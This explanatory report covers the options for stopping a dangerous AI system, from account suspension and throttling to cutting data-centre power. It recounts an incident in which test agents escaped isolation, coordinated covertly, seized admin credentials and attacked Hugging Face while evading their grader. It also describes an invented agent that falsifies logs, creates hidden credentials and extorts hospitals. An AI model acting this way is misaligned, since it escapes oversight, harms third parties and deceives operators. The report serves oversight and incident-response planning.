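# Stopping a Dangerous AI System by Degrees: The Options Between Doing Nothing and Destroying Data Centres

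## What has to be stopped, and the two extremes

Stopping a dangerous AI system means keeping a trained model from running, or limiting what it can do, after it has caused or begun to threaten serious harm. The company that trained the model, companies that rent out computers, electricity suppliers, courts and governments all have some power to do this. Their options range from closing one customer's account to destroying the buildings where the model runs. A lever is any measure that slows, restricts or stops an AI system, together with the authority to use it. Most practical levers lie between leaving the system alone and wrecking data centres, largely because of what a model physically is.

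### What a model is and where it runs

A trained model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights. The developer (the company that trains the model) sets the weights by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting them along the way. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model to get answers or actions from it, a process called inference.

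Training and inference consist mostly of calculations that can run in parallel. AI chips run these far more efficiently than ordinary processors, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. The developer often doesn't own the building. Cloud providers rent out computing power in their own data centres, while colocation companies rent out only space and electricity to customers who bring their own machines. A colocation company usually cannot see what those machines are computing.

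The weights are a file that is easy to copy, and developers keep copies at many sites to share the load and keep the model running if one site fails. Claude and ChatGPT each run in several data centres. Large cloud companies also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, so cutting the power at one site would not stop a popular model.

Training a model takes vastly more computing power than getting an answer from it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the trained model, called inference, takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The developer could generate about thirty billion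 such replies with the computation used for training.

A leading developer may train a model on a hundred thousand chips or more, wired together and working on one job for weeks or months. Such clusters have been growing for years, as Rahman (2024) showed in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. One copy of the finished model fits on a single server or rack, with anything from eight to several dozen chips. A great many sites can therefore run a frontier model, but few have enough chips to train one.

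Inference still takes a lot of computing power in total, because hundreds of millions of people want answers. ClearML's *Inference Is the New Bottleneck*, a vendor's blog post and so not a very strong source, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that inference makes up roughly two-thirds of all AI computing. But the total matters less here than how widely the computing power is spread. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If one copy of a model needed a hundred of those, the world's stock could run 200,000 copies at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of that stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's tentative estimate, and other organisations had the rest.

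Reducing a model's reach is a separate task from eliminating it. Closing the largest data centres would cut its reach enormously, but one surviving copy could still run on a rack of servers in a rented room.

Once a model's weights are published, stopping its use is close to hopeless. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose weights anyone can download, says that once released, they "cannot be recalled or contained". A leak or theft has much the same effect. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that limits on training help only before a dangerous model exists, and that afterwards governments have to restrict inference, mainly through the chips.

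### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions and divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control, which gives three kinds of incident.

In a case of misuse, the model works as built and a person uses it for something harmful, such as breaking into a company's network. The obvious response is to cut off that person's access. In an ordinary malfunction, the model fails at its job, for example by deleting records it was supposed to sort. Nobody wants that outcome, the software does nothing to prolong it, and the developer can fix the model or withdraw it.

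Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found no consensus. A workable one comes from RAND, an American research organisation, whose *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which is broad enough to cover the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI test agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Some scientific statements reserve the term for cases with no clear path back to human control.

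Stix and colleagues propose to settle this with three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The choice of lever makes much difference only for bounded loss of control, because stopping a deviation takes little force and nobody could use any after a strict loss of control.

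Loss of control differs from other incidents in practice because the system may work against the people trying to stop it, though it won't always. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental cases, such as many automated systems interacting faster than people can supervise, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system actively undermines human control. An accidental case tends to end when responders break the link between the interacting systems. An adversarial system can adapt. It might leave dormant copies behind, so responders who restore service before removing them may have to stop the system again.

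Real incidents will be hard to classify. If someone deliberately sets an AI system loose, for example, misuse can quickly become loss of control. Definitions of "incident" also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that some include harm that could have happened but didn't, while others exclude it. This matters to anyone who has authority to act only once an "incident" has begun.

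### Doing nothing

Leaving the system running disrupts nothing at first, and it is sometimes the right choice, because the alarm may be false and a needless shutdown hurts every hospital, school and business that relies on the service. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will encourage "crying wolf", which would make people slower to believe the next warning.

Waiting too long can make it impossible to act. Someone misusing the system will keep doing damage for as long as they have access. If someone copies the weights to machines elsewhere, the developer's own controls no longer work on those copies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail altogether if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. They also found that the safety frameworks published by AI companies set no clear threshold at which a loss of control should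 trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, inaction is the default while people argue about what to do.

### Attacking data centres

The best-known discussion of the opposite extreme concerns rival states, and accidents only indirectly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They argue that the first state to build it might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either possibility gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

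Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder that runs from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They don't recommend physical attacks, which they describe as "likely unnecessary" because they expect quieter sabotage to be enough. They want states to tell one another what the steps are, to build large data centres far from cities, and to accept inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

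Critics doubt that the threat would be a reliable deterrent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence needs red lines that rivals can monitor, and the ability and will to act on them. It also notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the scheme works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. The scheme is also likely to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a state would have to attack.

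Another problem with using the idea in an emergency is that it suits training much better than inference. A training run ties up one enormous, visible cluster for months, but once the model is finished, copies of the model file are stored in many buildings.

Nobody has bombed a data centre to stop an AI model, but the Iran war gives some idea of what would follow. In early March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. The company told customers that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that observers believed these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Banking, payments,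 delivery apps and business software failed across the region. The US military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude, but it was not known whether the strikes affected any of that work.

Six months later, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain region, and one of its three Emirati zones had lost all data not stored elsewhere, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. Striking data centres is a dreadful way to stop a model, because bystanders lose service, some of them lose data permanently, and anything with a copy elsewhere keeps running. Unlike those customers, a developer who wanted a model stopped would not restart it in another country, but that developer could switch it off without a missile strike.

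### Three measures with worldwide reach

If an AI system had already spread across the world, striking particular buildings would not be enough to stop it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assumed that an AI system outside human control was spreading globally and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He considered three ways of countering it that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. He left out local steps, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

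A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse comes from a nuclear explosion in space and can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer found that using one would make sense only under four conditions. The pulse would have to disable the right equipment, but nobody can know whether it would without trying it, and large data centres are likely to be shielded. There would have to be enough weapons, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. The damage would have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, though people would also lose power and communications. And other nuclear states would have to refrain from retaliating against what looked exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold. Where responders know which sites matter, he would rather cut the power to them.

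Shutting down the internet would aim to keep the system from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The internet has no central switch and is deliberately redundant, so a full shutdown would need many organisations in many countries to act together. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. A capable AI system might still find ways to communicate. A shutdown would also only contain the system, so people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

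The remaining idea is to use other AI programs to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer rates this as relatively more promising, partly because the defenders could give their programs whole data centres to run on. It is also the most speculative idea. Tightly restricted programs might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but loosening the restrictions could lead to a second loss of control.

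Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI system that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate beforehand, and that preventing the situation matters most. He tested only last resorts in the worst case, so his findings don't show that a system confined to a few sites can't be stopped. If anything, his conclusion about planning suggests the opposite, since he writes that authorities with plans already in place could rely on rapid local, regional and national responses.

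### Five tests for a lever

The extreme measures fail on speed and reliability, and gentler ones have to be judged on both too. Speed is the time from the first alarm to the measure taking effect, including the hours or months it takes to get permission. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions, which would rule out any measure that first needs a committee's approval. Reliability is whether the measure reaches every copy of the system that matters and keeps working when a person or an AI tries to get round it.

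Collateral damage is the harm to people and services that had no part in the incident. The risk of it also slows the response, because officials hesitate over measures that might wreck a power grid. Gruetzemacher argues that they would be more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown if they knew society could withstand it, so he wants governments to invest in food, medicine and power supplies that can survive one.

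Potential for abuse is a separate concern from effectiveness, because a method of stopping dangerous AI can work well and still be misused. Whoever can switch off a dangerous model can probably also switch off a competitor's model, or one that a government finds politically inconvenient. Barnett and colleagues, who favour building the capacity for a halt, concede that their measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority".

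Finally, the holder is the person or body able to carry out the measure, who may not be the one entitled to order it. A judge can order a shutdown but has no access to the machines, while the colocation technician who could disconnect them in minutes usually has no right to.

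## How the possible responses are ranked

Researchers have ranked the measures by the damage each does, by the part of the system it acts on, and by the kind of incident it suits. They all prefer a narrow measure to a broad one when either would work. They disagree about whether responders should start with the mildest measure and work upwards, which matters a great deal if the AI system is working against the responders.

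### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues describe a ladder of six steps. The paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, is about when it would make sense to cut a data centre's electricity, so the ladder begins with everything people would try first. The paper mainly concerns AI agents, which are models connected to software tools that let them run programs, send messages or spend money.

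1. Detection and monitoring. The developer and the operator watch what the system does. They will miss trouble if the system conceals its activity or if nobody pays enough attention.
2. Voluntary disconnection. The developer or a cloud provider takes the system off the network, or revokes its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let software use an account). The agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about.
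3. Shutting down the model. The developer stops running it, but copies may already be running on machines that the developer doesn't control.
4. Shutting down the facility. The company that runs the data centre switches off the machines. That company may be unwilling, impossible to reach or itself compromised. A court order could overcome a refusal, but not quickly.
5. Compelled disconnection. Officials make the colocation company, the carriers that link the site to the internet and the exchanges where networks meet cut the site off. They have to reach many private firms, one missed connection leaves a way out, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited to the job.
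6. Disconnection from the grid. A utility, a grid operator or the government cuts the supply. Backup power may keep the site running, or the agent may find computing power outside US jurisdiction.

Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive step. Voluntary steps also come before forced ones. Steps 2 and 5 both take a system off the network, but in step 2 a company does it willingly, while in step 5 officials have to force many companies to do it. In later steps, the people acting also tend to know less about the AI system. A developer can stop one model, while a utility can only cut power to a whole site, including anything else that runs there.

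The second step is more powerful than it sounds. A model only produces output, and a separate, conventional program turns that output into actions, as Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026). If the model outputs a request to send an email, no email goes out until the program that holds the email account sends it. Revoking a credential or closing an account therefore stops the agent whatever the model writes, provided that responders know which accounts to close.

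Colgan and colleagues identify four ways the early steps could fail: the developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer may be unable to act, the AI system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may take too long to agree that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so several could easily happen at once.

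Having six steps gives less protection than the number suggests, because one failure can make others more likely. A system that can falsify its operator's monitoring, for example, also makes it less likely that anyone will revoke its credentials or call the data centre. If each step failed one time in five, to use an invented figure, and the failures were independent, all six would fail about once in 15,600 cases. Because the failures are linked, all six would fail together more often than that.

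The evidence for these weaknesses is uneven. Colgan and colleagues report signs that agents in testing may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about. For the later steps, they rely mainly on the law and on how data centres work. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), they conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that a court order could take so long that the agent copies itself elsewhere first. They leave out agents that can move to new machines faster than anyone can issue an order, because cutting the power is unlikely to stop them.

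### Levels, owners and actions

*AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, divides an AI system into levels. These run from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let the system act, but they are not steps to be taken in order. Each level has one or more owners, meaning whoever has the technical control needed to carry out a shutdown. An owner in this sense is the same as a holder, and may be neither the developer nor the legal owner of the equipment.

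Each level also has a range of actions, some "surgical" and some "blunt". An owner can block a single network address for a while or disconnect a great many, and can disconnect one chip in a data centre or the whole building. Ranking by level alone would therefore be misleading, because unplugging one chip disturbs far fewer people than blocking thousands of network addresses. But a narrow action is only available to someone who can target it, so the company that owns the machines can disconnect a single chip but the electricity supplier can't.

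The CSET scheme matches the action to the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the company could block the criminal's IP address or restrict access to the model's API. If an agent has escaped from a test environment without its operator noticing, responders may need several broader measures and much more coordination. Whoever issues the order has to know where the incident is coming from, which effective measure is least disruptive, who can carry it out, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

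The first of those questions can take days to answer. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's defenders shut the attack down without finding out who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to work out that the agents were its own. Hugging Face could defend its own systems in the meantime, but nobody could have ordered the right developer to do anything.

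Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also gives a reason to judge carefully which measure is least disruptive. He compares AI agents with older machines. Anyone can press a button to stop an escalator, usually safely. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the very release it should prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. Stopping one train affects others across the network. Agents can combine all these difficulties and may also resist being stopped. An agent halfway through changing a hospital's records might do less damage if someone let it finish that task and gave it no new ones than if someone cut the power.

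His survey of past incidents suggests that the most common problem is more basic. Two language models from different laboratories classified about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and Perez analysed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80 percent, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could in principle have stopped it, what was missing depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and autonomous systems, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. The database is a rough sample and probably misses cases that someone stopped early, but it suggests that the owner's column in such a scheme would often be blank or list someone with no right to act.

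### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher also ranks responses, but first separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. For accidental cases he recommends circuit-breakers, which are set up in advance and trip automatically when activity passes some limit. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall very fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. The aim is to slow things down, find the fault and start again soon.

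Adversarial cases call for escalation. People decide on each step deliberately, more senior officials authorise the more severe steps, and nobody lifts a measure until they have verified that the system is no longer a threat. Both approaches use three classes of response, which differ in how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Reach | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
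| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI programs to counter it |
| 1 | Significant parts of the computing or communications infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, emergency limits on computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international response |
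| 2 | Critical infrastructure very widely | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, severed cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic collateral damage |

The gap between Class 0 and Class 1 may be very large. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be confined to two or three, because it would probably involve many cooperating agents or many scattered copies. If so, responders who have run out of local measures would have few moderate ones left.

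He would move up a class only if the damage from the incident were roughly as great as the damage the response would do. He generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2, since a false alarm could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. He also wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, so that the system disconnects if something disables the breaker. This default causes more needless outages, which are tolerable for one group of agents but much less so for a national network.

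OpenAI is working on the smallest kind of automatic breaker. After the Hugging Face break-in, it overhauled its response system with the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The break-in would have been hard to place in the table. It looks accidental because hundreds of agents began coordinating without anyone intending it, but it also looks adversarial because they set about evading the program that graded them.

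Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell the two apart when an incident begins, and this is its biggest practical weakness. A cautious compromise would be to let the breaker trip immediately and keep the system off until someone has ruled out an adversarial cause. Customers would wait longer for service, but the first response would not depend on a diagnosis that might take days.

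### When a mild response is worth its cost

Mild measures can be worth having even if they often fail. The figures in the following calculation are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, and L the loss if it is real and nobody acts. A measure averts a share q of that loss and costs K, which people pay whether or not the alarm is real. Acting is better than doing nothing when

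p · q · L > K

Suppose the loss at stake is $10 billion, and throttling the system would avert 30 percent of it and cost $10 million. Throttling then pays when p is above $10 million ÷ (0.3 × $10 billion), or about 0.33 percent (one chance in 300).

A full shutdown would avert 90 percent of the loss but cost $500 million. It is better than doing nothing when p is above about 5.6 percent. It would cost $490 million more than throttling and avert another 60 percent of the loss, so it is better than throttling only when p is above about 8.2 percent. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, including both the measure and the harm it fails to prevent.

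| Chance the alarm is real | Do nothing | Throttle | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10m | $17m | $501m |
| 2% | $200m | $150m | $520m |
| 5% | $500m | $360m | $550m |
| 10% | $1,000m | $710m | $600m |
| 20% | $2,000m | $1,410m | $700m |

A sensible responder who had only an off switch would do nothing about an alarm with a 5 percent chance of being real. Throttling gives that responder a useful option. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system.

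The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the loss. If $100 billion were at stake and everything else stayed the same, the threshold above which shutdown beats throttling would be about 0.8 percent. Gruetzemacher's rule compares the damage from the incident with the damage from the response, which is fair when the alarm is certainly real and the response certainly works. If the alarm has a 10 percent chance of being real and the response averts 90 percent of the loss, the loss needs to be about eleven times the damage from the response to justify it. Gruetzemacher partly makes up for leaving out these probabilities by demanding very high confidence before anyone uses Class 2.

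The decision-maker's own costs and losses may also differ from everyone else's. Suppose the developer would pay the whole cost of a shutdown but suffer only a tenth of the loss, while strangers suffered the rest. On the same assumptions, it would prefer throttling to a shutdown until it was about 82 percent sure the alarm was real. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who studied the worldwide measures, made a similar point to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article in *Scientific American*. He thinks a local cut-off is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but companies' incentives discourage using one.

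A larger omission is time. The calculation assumes that responders choose only once, but they can throttle a system, investigate and then decide whether to go further. Suppose a day of throttling still costs $10 million, and by the end of it responders know for certain whether the alarm is real. If the initial chance that it is real is 5 percent, throttling first has a lower expected cost than an immediate shutdown, however much damage the delay allows. If the chance is 20 percent, throttling first is better only if the two measures together still avert just over 70 percent of the loss. Waiting for more information gets harder to justify as the alarm becomes more credible.

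An adversarial system could disrupt the calculation more seriously. It might take throttling as a warning and copy itself elsewhere, in which case throttling would prevent no harm and a later shutdown would prevent much less. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. Hard action is most useful in that period, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to escalate step by step. If a system may be about to copy itself, responders would do better to isolate it completely at the start, provided they can do so without shutting off everyone else.

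Such a system could also distort the estimate of p by hiding evidence. A high value of q depends on several assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an off switch works only if people spot the danger in time, can reach the parts that matter, and can interrupt them without creating a worse hazard. Even then, switching off a system doesn't undo what other people and machines have already done with its output.

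### An agent on rented machines

An invented case from Colgan and colleagues involves most of these difficulties. A developer licenses a frontier model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further to carry out commercial cyber operations. The resulting agent runs on capacity the firm leases in a colocation data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting money from them, which it calls consulting fees. It adapts faster than the people trying to keep it out.

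Monitoring fails because the agent gives the firm false logs that look normal. Revoking credentials fails because the agent has created more of them under the firm's own verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list. If responders close the accounts they know about, the agent can carry on through the others. Shutting down the model fails because the licence lets the developer restrict what the firm builds and sells, but gives it no control over the modified agent or the machines running it. Withdrawing the original model from the developer's own service would not affect this copy.

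That leaves the company that runs the data centre, which could refuse to act, be hard to reach or be compromised itself. It can't see the computations, and it has a paying customer whose logs show nothing wrong. If the customer believed the warning, it could ask for its machines to be switched off that afternoon. If it trusted its logs, the victims or the authorities would probably need a court order, and the agent would keep working while they argued for one.

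Officials could try to cut the site's network connections instead, but they would have to find every carrier serving it and persuade or compel each one. Cutting the grid supply would affect the other tenants, and backup generators might keep the site running. Even after a successful shutdown, hundreds of organisations would have to replace stolen credentials and check their systems.

The cheap throttling in the calculation is not available in this case, because the developer has no access to the agent and the firm sees no reason to slow it down. This would have been easiest to fix when they signed the licence. If the developer had insisted on a way to suspend modified copies, and had built one that the agent could not disable, the third step might have worked before anyone went to court.

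## What developers can do to their own systems

When a developer runs a model on machines it controls, customers use the model through an app or an API (an interface through which other companies' programs send requests) and never receive the weights. Every request passes through the developer's software first, so the developer can refuse it, delay it or send it to a different model without asking anyone. In the invented cyber operations case, the developer had given up this control by licensing out a copy of the model.

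### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) named these measures in *Deployment corrections*, adapting the idea from cybersecurity, where companies plan for the break-ins they fail to prevent. Developers test models before release, but tests miss some problems, and users sometimes find ways to make a released model more capable. O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers to be able to restrict such a model quickly. They sorted the restrictions into five categories. Four limit who can use the model, how often they can use it, which capabilities or features it offers, and what it can be used for. The fifth is complete shutdown.

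Restricting users usually means suspending accounts, which is the narrowest measure and suits misuse by people the developer can identify. If the developer can't tell who is responsible, it can limit access to customers it has already approved, but this cuts off many innocent users.

Limits on how often an account can send requests work particularly well on agents, because an agent sends the model a request for each step of its work. An agent that needs 600 requests to finish a job would take one hour at 600 requests an hour and ten hours at 60. Someone typing questions into a chat window would hardly notice the lower limit. These limits do much less against a person who controls many accounts.

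The developer can also disable a capability for everyone. It might filter out answers about dangerous biology, reduce the amount of text the model can process at once, or remove the tools that let an agent run programs and reach the internet. Restricting what the system may be used for, such as by banning high-stakes uses, is weaker because the developer has to trust its customers or catch them breaking the rule.

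If the trouble began with an update, the developer can restore the earlier version of the model. Customers then keep a working service, though perhaps a slightly worse one, provided the older version doesn't have the same fault. The developer can also stop inference, which ends all output from the model but leaves the weights in place for a restart. Withdrawal takes the model off the market, and O'Brien and colleagues include destroying the model in this category. Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026, though it was following an order.

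O'Brien and colleagues use an invented case to show how the measures combine. A company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour, and agents that used to stall after a few minutes become useful. Journalists then discover that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government, while other agents are stealing trade secrets about computer chips. Following a plan prepared for this kind of misuse, the company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and informs customers, government agencies and other developers. Finding the culprits and adding safeguards takes several months, after which the company lifts the limit.

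The company in this story responds well because it has already decided what would trigger a restriction, who can order one and which customers to spare, but it still learns about the problem from the press.

### What developers promise

Developers have published a good deal about when they would hold a model back. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a common commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable safeguards are ready. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers policies from twelve companies in its later version of the document.

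Developers are vaguer about stopping a model that is already running. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan in which staff judge an incident's severity, notify the right teams and act to "mitigate and contain" it. The public description doesn't specify which measures they would use or how quickly they would act. *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, identifies similar gaps. For example, Anthropic's deployment standard for its riskier models calls for "rapid remediation", but the institute objected that such requirements set high-level outcomes without measurable protocols.

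The safeguards for particular products are more concrete. According to the same assessment, OpenAI used automatic classifiers to monitor the use of GPT-5 in real time, along with enforcement against individual accounts. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on its models, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a single conversation. The agent doesn't wait for the review, so it may do something harmful before the system stops the conversation. OpenAI also warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

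OpenAI has also used a graded correction internally. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. OpenAI noticed the problem itself, and only its own employees lost access.

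### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

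OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents gaining internet access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the signals.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. OpenAI says in its technical report that responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

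Late on 4 July, the agents sent that service so much traffic that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. These measures were sensible but aimed at the service, so the same models could try again. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

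The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and activity then wound down, but METR's investigators couldn't establish why the runs ended. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

An attack on its own network finally alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security monitoring picked up unusual use of internal credentials. Over the next few hours, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. The table shows how long OpenAI took to stop each part of the system, based on the times in its report.

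| Time since the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 5 hours 34 minutes | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| About 13 hours | Deleted an administrator account that an agent had created the previous afternoon |
| By the end of the next day | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all and severely restricted the research environment's network access |
| 4 days | Reported all work with the research model's family shut down, and locked its weights |
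| 6 days | Stopped all training and inference for the research model and models derived from it |
| 10 days | Found and shut down one more saved version from the same family |

OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July, almost by chance. It had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was looking at the same break-in when Hugging Face replied that it had already done so.

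Once OpenAI's responders had decided to act, they stopped one evaluation and then one family of models, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customer data. No utility or court could have been that precise. But this should have been an easy case, since no customers were using the research model and OpenAI controlled the environment it ran in. OpenAI still took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs and ten days to find the last version.

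Almost everything public about the response comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and examined more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, but their remit ended at 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked for the logs and didn't get them. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Casar (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, that the company had let evaluations continue each time, and that none of the agents had alerted a human.

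### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new procedure, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), makes pausing the default when responders are unsure whether an alert is a false alarm. Automated monitors examine what a model does and the reasoning it writes down as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

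If everything works, about an hour passes between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers eleven and a half hours after they first extracted internal data from the company. An hour might be far too long to stop a faster system, or one that only needed to copy a file.

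The default probably matters more than the time limit. On 27 June, the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, an evaluation stops unless somebody justifies continuing it.

Even the new rule might not have helped in June, because the alert wasn't exactly false. Responders correctly worked out that a cybersecurity test was producing activity that looked like hacking, and they judged it acceptable. Staff could make the same mistake under the new rule by treating a known cause as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make that mistake less likely.

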